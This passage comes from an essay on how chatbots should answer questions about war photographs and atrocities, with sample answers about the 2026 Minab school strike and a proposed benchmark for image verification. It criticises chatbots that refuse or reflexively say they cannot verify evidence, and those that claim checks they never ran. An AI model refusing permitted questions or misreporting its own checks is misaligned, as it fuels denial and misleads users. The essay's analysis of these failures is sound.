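> I can't verify this photograph yet. I found no earlier copy, but image searches miss a lot, so it could still be old. The shop sign is in Persian, which fits the city you named and many others. Two news agencies have reported explosions there this morning, and their reports don't depend on this picture. A second photograph of the building from another angle would help. I last checked at 11:40.

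The chatbot must describe accurately what it did. A chatbot without an image search should say that it has not run one, which fits OpenAI's new section on capabilities and limits. If no agency has reported anything, the chatbot should say so and add that this is normal in the first hour. It will not have to retract these statements whether the photograph turns out to be authentic or fake.

The fourth question is whether the fake picture of a funeral in Minab means that no children died. "The image is AI-generated, and claims about the funeral remain unverified" would be a poor answer, because it lets the reader draw the wrong conclusion. A better one starts with the deaths:

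> No, many children died. The United States struck the school on 28 February 2026, and the monitoring group Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. Satellite images and verified videos show the damage. The funeral picture you saw is AI-generated, as the account that seems to have posted it first has admitted, but none of the other evidence depends on it.

In March, Full Fact also separated the picture from the event, writing that the strike "did reportedly happen" but that the image was fake. It did the same with an image that seemed to incriminate the other side. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* reports that Iranian authorities killed thousands of people in the January crackdown on protesters, but that this picture was most likely AI-generated. Full Fact used "reportedly" only for the school strike,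 which was reasonable because the strike was a few days old and journalists had not yet been able to confirm the details. By December the word would be misleading, so a chatbot that draws on the March article has to update it.

The last question, who struck a site that is still under investigation, has different good answers at different times. On 12 March 2026 a poor answer about Minab would have been: "The United States and Iran blame each other, so nobody knows." The evidence already supported something more definite:

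> The United States was probably responsible, although it has not published a finding. The New York Times reported yesterday that a US military inquiry had provisionally reached this conclusion. A verified video also shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and only US forces are known to be using Tomahawks in this war. President Trump has blamed Iran. His defense secretary has said only that the strike is under investigation.

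A chatbot searching the web that week could easily have overcounted its sources. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* is a reprint of the New York Times report. The phrase "reported findings" in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) refers to the same report. The Intercept had its own sources, two US officials, but stated the American role as fact in its headline. All of these articles describe one unpublished inquiry, so they are not separate findings. The satellite images and the missile video are separate evidence.

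By December the first word of the answer should no longer be "probably":

> The United States carried out the strike. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe both that it did and that the strike was a war crime. No court has ruled on either point. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November.

An official told Egypt Independent that independent investigators had sent their findings to the US military's Central Command in April, and that the military then wanted to look further into failures going back years. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that members of Congress called for publication in July. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published the findings by 26 November. If a chatbot waited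 for the accused government to publish before naming a culprit, that government could keep the question open by staying silent. By late November, specialists were already taking the American role as given and examining whether the strike broke the law of war, as Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) do in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

### What if the official finding is wrong?

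Official findings can be mistaken, as parts of the Galić trial judgment were, and governments can pressure the people who write them, as Helena Ranta says Finnish officials did over Račak. Respected non-governmental organizations also make mistakes, as Amnesty International did over the Kuwaiti incubators.

Naming the body that made a finding and its standard of proof helps readers judge the finding but doesn't make it correct, so a chatbot should also name the strongest piece of evidence, as the Douma answer above does with the chemical traces. If a well-informed critic disputes the finding, the chatbot should say who the critic is and what the argument is about. It should be much more reluctant to overrule investigators based on its own reading of a photograph, because chatbots have read photographs badly so far.

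The rule needs an exception when no official body has reported yet. Satellite images contradicted Russia's account of the bodies in Bucha within days, and a chatbot could have described the images without waiting for a court. The rule needs another exception when the only finding comes from a party to the conflict. If an army clears itself, a chatbot should report that as the army's claim. An admission against the army's own interest deserves more weight, which is why the leaked American inquiry mattered so much in March.

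Samokhodskyi would like policymakers and AI developers to agree on a shared baseline of established facts, because without one developers may treat even a well-documented event as contested. But it would be hard to decide who writes the baseline. Governments would lobby to include their own versions, and a list from late 1990 might well have contained the since-discredited story that Iraqi soldiers took babies out of incubators in Kuwait. A baseline would be safer if every entry included a date, the main evidence and a way to challenge it.

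### Credulity and caution

Propagandists can exploit people's willingness to believe as easily as their doubt. In December 1989, a chatbot that always sided with apparent victims would have wrongly told people that the corpses in Timișoara showed signs of torture. Under the rules, a chatbot should therefore have evidence before it calls a picture either real or fake.

Treating the image and the event as separate questions creates a subtler risk. If the picture is fake and there is no other evidence, saying "this image is fake, but that doesn't mean the event didn't happen" could lead people to keep believing in an invented massacre. The statement is true but omits the most important fact, so the chatbot should add that it looked for other evidence and found none. This addition would have been false at Minab, where there was plenty of other evidence.

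Too much caution also helps deniers. Alimardani and Rigot borrow the phrase "ambient uncertainty" from shirin anlen, a researcher at the human rights organization WITNESS, to describe a state in which people doubt everything they see from a war. A chatbot that answered "I can't verify this" to every war photograph would add to that uncertainty, and a denier could post the answer as a sign that even AI can't confirm the evidence.

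Part of the remedy is for a chatbot that abstains to say what it checked, what is missing and what would settle the matter, and to stop abstaining once the evidence arrives. Wording matters too, because people crop screenshots. If the chatbot writes "I can't verify this photograph. The strike itself is well documented," someone can easily crop out the second sentence. "The strike is well documented, but I can't verify this photograph of it" is harder to crop in a misleading way.

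Refusing to answer is usually worse. Samokhodskyi argues that when Western AI companies restrict access in countries such as Belarus, they leave those markets to Yandex and DeepSeek. His argument is about whole markets, and he gives no figures on where the users go, but it also applies to a student who asks about Srebrenica, gets a refusal and searches elsewhere. Refusals can also be a form of censorship. Yandex's Alice refused 86% of his questions in English.

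### Where safety comes first

It can be dangerous for an AI to say only that it can't verify something, even when that is true. If someone in Tehran had asked a chatbot in June 2025 whether an Israeli air strike warning was genuine or one of the forgeries then circulating, "I can't verify this message" would not have been enough. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, models should suggest safety precautions and admit they lack expertise when there is immediate danger.

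For an air strike warning, that could mean advising the person to take cover first and check the message afterwards. An unnecessary hour in a shelter does much less harm than ignoring a genuine warning. The chatbot should not endorse any escape route named in the message, because a forger could have chosen it. Even the genuine Israeli notices sometimes described areas of the city vaguely or inaccurately.

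Tracing a record's origin can also endanger the person who made it. Working out which doorway a photographer stood in would help authenticate one of the pictures of bloodstained pavement from Iran's January crackdown, but it would also help the police find the photographer. A chatbot can confirm the city, if the evidence allows, and decline to narrow the location further.

### Historians and novelists

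Historians need to read atrocity denial, and novelists sometimes need to write it. OpenAI's October 2025 rules already allow much of the historian's work. They let a model translate, summarize or analyse sensitive text that the user supplies, even if the model would have refused to write it. They also let it quote propaganda in an educational setting if it labels the quotation and explains what is wrong with it. So if a historian pastes in a Bosnian Serb communiqué from July 1995 and asks for a translation, a chatbot should translate it faithfully, without softening the lies.

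A novelist's request for new text is harder to handle. If a character gives a speech claiming that nobody died at Srebrenica, citing DNA results in the middle would ruin the speech. This case needs an exception to the rule about reporting a denial together with the test results, and the correction can go in a sentence outside the speech. A chatbot should decline to write the same words as fact in a fake news article or a post ready for social media, because readers will see them without the surrounding context. It should offer a labelled analysis of the denier's arguments instead.

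This line will not stop a determined propagandist, who can ask for a novel and copy out the speech. But that person could also write the speech without help, and a chatbot that refused to write any denial in fiction would certainly fail honest writers. The chatbot cannot check who is a novelist, so it makes more sense to decide by how the finished text will look to a reader than by who claims to be asking.

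An AI should take particular care with short formats, even when nobody asks it to deny an atrocity. Ortu and colleagues found that neutral requests for social media posts and museum labels produced some of the highest rates of non-factual answers, while fact checks and textbook passages produced some of the lowest. Their examples of softened language include describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict." An AI writing a museum label can leave out the tribunal's standard of proof, but it has to include who killed whom.

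### A proposed test

It takes testing to find out whether models can follow such rules, and Full Fact points out that there is no independent, public-interest mechanism for checking chatbots systematically. The charity is developing its own benchmark. A test for war evidence would need some features that the existing audits lack.

The test items should come in matched pairs. An authentic photograph from Minab could go with the AI-generated funeral picture, and an authentic photograph of hunger in Gaza with an old one from Yemen miscaptioned as Gaza. Questions about events need pairs too. A model that affirms every reported atrocity would do well on Srebrenica, so the test should also include a false report, such as the story that Iraqi soldiers took babies out of incubators in Kuwait.

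Each item then needs a neutral question and two leading ones, such as "Why are they passing off this old photo as new?" and "Doesn't this prove what they did?" The researchers would ask all three in several languages, including those of the accused side and the victims. The accused parties should vary as well, with enough cases for each that a single event doesn't determine a party's rate. Iran had the worst rate of any country in Ortu and colleagues' benchmark, but that rate was based on one event.

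With 40 pairs, three wordings, four languages and five repeats of every question, the test would produce 4,800 answers but still include only 40 authentic images. If a model wrongly dismisses 10% of all such images, chance alone could easily put the measured rate anywhere between about 1% and 19%. With 400 authentic images, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%. Adding images therefore improves precision more than adding repeats, which is especially important when comparing how a model treats two accused parties.

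Testers should use the chatbots that the public uses and upload the actual image files, which would meet Google's and OpenAI's objections to Full Fact's trial. They should keep some items secret, so that companies can't train on them, and add new ones during the first hours of real events. They should also record what a careful checker could have known at the time, because "I can't verify this" is the right answer if nobody could have verified a picture that day. It is a *needless abstention* only if the evidence was available.

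The test should report false dismissals, false authentications and needless abstentions separately, because reducing one can increase another. Suppose that it contains 100 authentic and 100 false images, all of which a careful checker could resolve, and that a model forms these impressions of them:

| Model's impression | Authentic images | False images |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly real | 60 | 5 |
| Probably real | 25 | 10 |
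| Probably false | 10 | 25 |
| Clearly false | 5 | 60 |

The company can't change these impressions without improving the model or its tools, but it can decide how the model turns them into answers.

| Policy | False dismissals | False authentications | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an image real unless it looks clearly false | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Call an image false unless it looks clearly real | 40 | 5 | 0 |
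| Always go with the likelier verdict | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Answer only when the impression is clear | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| Never give a verdict | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The trusting policy in the top row and the suspicious one below it both get 155 of 200 images right, so accuracy alone (77.5%) doesn't distinguish them. But the trusting policy's errors mostly help forgers, while the suspicious policy's errors mostly help deniers. Never giving a verdict would avoid both kinds of error, but it would also be useless.

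Better evidence can reduce all three errors at once. Suppose a real reverse image search sharpens the AI's impressions, so that 80 authentic images look clearly real, 12 probably real, five probably false and three clearly false, and the false images show the reverse pattern. If the AI answered only when its impression was clear, it would make three false dismissals, three false authentications and 34 needless abstentions.

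A company that trains a model to do well on a combined score also has to decide how heavily to penalize an abstention compared with a wrong verdict. If an abstention loses one point and a wrong verdict loses *C* points, the model does best by abstaining whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1/*C*. That threshold is 10% at *C* = 10 and 25% at *C* = 4. A plain accuracy score gives no credit for either a wrong verdict or an abstention, which amounts to setting *C* = 1. The model should then always guess, because abstaining never improves its score.
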